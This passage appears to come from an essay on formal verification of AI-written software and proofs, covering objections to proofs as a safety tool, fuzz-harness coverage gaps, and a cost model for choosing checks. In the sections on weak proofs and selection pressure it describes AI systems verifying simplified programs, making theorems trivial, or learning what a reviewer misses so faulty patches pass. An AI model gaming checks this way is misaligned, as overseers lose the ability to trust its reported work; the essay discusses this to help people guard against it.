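Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, is more sceptical in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches to AI safety, but thinks the usual reasons for promoting it are insufficient.

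- **Proofs about model weights.** Even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating its approximate computer arithmetic as exact would simplify the proof, but the results would not apply to the real model.
- **Proofs about the world.** To prove that an AI system will act safely, somebody needs a mathematical model of its surroundings, and must then show that this model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which would require far more biology than anyone knows.
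- **Verified tools in place of general AI.** He supports using AI to write verified software. But he expects machine learning to keep outperforming ordinary software at some tasks, and says that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers.

These objections are strong against claims that proofs can make AI systems safe in general, but they have little bearing on whether to verify a theorem or a sorting program. They also don't rule out proofs about how a model runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that can prove cryptographically that a particular model generated a particular reply. Its developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Such a proof doesn't answer the objection about weights, because it shows only that the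 provider ran the model correctly, not that the reply is true or safe.

Donaldson and his collaborators have a related project, Keystone, to verify the software that runs language models. This software has an unusually clear specification, because the model's calculation of the next token is an exact function of its weights and the preceding text, but nobody has a comparable specification of what makes an answer good.

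### A valid proof of too little

Formal-methods specialists who welcome AI-written proofs also warn that the results can be poor or misleading. An AI system may replace a complicated program with a simpler one and verify that instead, or define a concept in a way that makes the theorem trivial. A proof may also assume that the program always finishes, when failure to finish is the bug.

The OSS-Verify project, by Anthropic and the company Theorem, shows how a proof can cover less than its label suggests. The project takes a *fuzz harness*, a small program that passes test data to a software library, and states as a theorem that the program never crashes on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. An AI agent then proves the theorem in Rocq. The project did this for 239 harnesses from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

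Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-QED* that a harness typically makes one fixed sequence of calls to a library, while other programs may use the library differently. In their example, a library reads data in chunks but checks each request against the total amount of data, not the amount remaining. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second request starts at byte 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof that the harness never crashes is valid even though the library has a serious bug.

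The researchers propose harnesses that turn the input into any permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. They expect proofs about these harnesses to be harder, because the prover must handle sequences of any length. They think the main difficulty has shifted from proving things to deciding what to prove.

This danger grows when AI systems write the specifications too. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may then feel safer than they should.

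### Does better informal checking make formal proofs less important?

If models and people get better at finding mistakes by reading and testing, formal proofs may become less necessary, depending on how many errors the informal checks still miss and how much harm those errors do.

Suppose 95% of an AI system's software patches are right, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 patches, the reviewer accepts 855 right ones and 2.5 wrong ones on average, so about 0.3% of the accepted patches are wrong. If a wrong patch costs $1,000 to fix, even a perfect formal check would save only about $3 per accepted patch. Halving the reviewer's false acceptance rate would reduce that saving to about $1.50, so in this case better informal checking makes formal proofs less important.

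That conclusion requires low stakes, a high base rate and a reviewer whose errors nobody is exploiting. It fails if any of these changes:

| What changes | Accepted patches that are wrong | Most a formal check could save, per accepted patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | $3 |
| A wrong patch costs $10 million | 0.3% | $29,000 |
| Only 10% of patches are right | 33% | $333 |
| The AI system learns what the reviewer misses, and 80% of wrong patches pass | 4.5% | $45 |

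Selection pressure is the hardest of these to notice, because the reviewer's earlier test results would still show a false acceptance rate of 5%. Progress in AI can have a similar effect without any cheating, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but those it makes may be harder to spot, as with the patches that passed the hidden tests in SWE-Proof.

A formal check also has to be better than the informal one it replaces. Verifying competition programs against GPT-5.5's specifications was no better than checking them informally, because many of the specifications did not match the problem.

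This is why better informal checking can also make formal proofs more valuable. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with what the user wanted, and the result is more reliable when they make fewer mistakes. In the earlier example, a better specification reviewer helped, but a perfect verifier would not have.

Informal methods can also suggest properties to prove. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an AI agent that infers properties that a program should always have, then looks for counterexamples by running the program on many inputs. The agent found bugs in widely used Python packages, including NumPy and SciPy. Hatfield-Dodds, one of the researchers, favours this kind of testing, but a property that passes it would also be a good candidate for a formal specification. Donaldson similarly recommends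 testing specifications, including by fuzzing, before relying on proofs about them.

Formal methods can help reviewers in return. In Vero, agents could submit a formal proof that no program can meet a given specification, or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs revealed several errors that the researchers had missed when they reviewed the specifications by hand.

As informal checking improves, fewer ordinary outputs will need a formal proof, but formal proofs will become more valuable where the stakes justify them. This suggests that formal verification will have a smaller role in everyday software than Kleppmann predicts, at least while specifications take a lot of work to write, and a large role in critical software and long proofs.

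### A procedure for choosing a check

1. **State the claim.** Write down what must be true in enough detail for someone else to recognise a counterexample. If nobody can express it formally, or nobody available can review the formal version, rely mainly on tests and expert reading, and formalise only the parts that allow it.
2. **Estimate the cost of one false acceptance.** Include losses to users and to anyone who builds on the result.
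3. **Estimate the total loss under informal checking.** Multiply that cost by the number of outputs you expect to accept and by the share of them likely to be wrong. Measure this share on similar outputs if you can.
4. **Adjust for selection pressure.** Assume a higher share of errors if the AI system trained against the check, saw the tests or submitted only the best of many attempts. If attackers will search for the remaining faults, assume that they will find the most damaging ones.
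5. **Compare the loss a proof would prevent with its full cost.** Include the specification, its review, the proof and later updates. If you choose a formal check, use the time it saves to examine the statement and whatever the proof leaves out.

The table applies these steps to three common cases.

| | Routine patch | Cryptographic library | Research theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false acceptance | Usually low | Very high | Depends on what others build on it |
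| Volume | High | Low | Growing quickly |
| Selection pressure | High if the model can see the tests | High, from attackers | High if the prover trained against the checker |
| Stating the claim | Often difficult | Fairly easy for most functions | Easy if Lean has the definitions |
| Main check | Hidden tests and a search for counterexamples | Formal proof, plus tests of the running code | Lean proof, plus expert review of the statement |

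Suppose a team accepts 1,000 routine patches a year, 5% of them are wrong despite tests and review, and each wrong one costs $200 to find and reverse. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. If a programmer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour on each specification, the specifications alone cost $50,000, so formal verification is not worthwhile even if the proofs are free. The team would do better to hide the tests from the model that writes the patches and have another model look for counterexamples, as in SWE-Proof.

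The answer changes if the team already has a good specification. Ma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 read about 376,000 tokens per attempt when they gave it a specification, compared with 200,000 when it worked without help. Requiring a proof as well changed the total by less than 6%, so a team that has a specification might as well ask for the proof. Patches that affect payments, access rights or the deletion of data are not routine and may justify writing a specification from scratch.

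A mistake in a cryptographic library can affect every program that uses it, and attackers have strong reasons to look for mistakes. Published standards usually define the correct output exactly, which gives the proof a clear claim to establish. The proof should cover every permitted sequence of calls, not just the one in a test harness. It should also cover leaks of secret information through running time, which a specification of the output alone would miss.

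FlashProve includes a formal proof, but its developers don't promise that the paper, the protocol formalised in Lean and the running code all agree. They wrote a slow verifier in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only what the protocol's soundness theorem covers, and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. This is a sensible arrangement for a cryptographic library too, but tests connect the fast verifier to the verified one, so the coverage of those tests matters.

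Testing is still worth paying for after code has been formally verified. According to Inc. Russia, the software-testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more bugs in the verified code with its own tests. Projects also need to budget for updates to verified code. Apple has verified its cryptographic library, but it is cautious about changing the code because the audits take a long time.

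If Lean's library has the definitions needed for a research theorem, the author should supply a formal proof, and someone else should prepare the statement and run the checks for untrusted proofs. Some mathematicians already wait for Lean verification before they announce a result. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Tristan Buckmaster held back one of his results on fluid equations because the verification had not finished.

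Once a specialist has approved the statement and definitions, a reader can cite the theorem without checking anything further. A reader who wants to extend the method also needs to check the written argument or work from the Lean proof.

In some fields a complete formal proof may still take too much work. One measure of this work is the *de Bruijn factor*, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. A reader of the same blog reported factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines. Tao's compromise is a good choice in such cases. The author can formalise the step most likely to be wrong and list every theorem it assumes, so specialists know which parts they still have to read.
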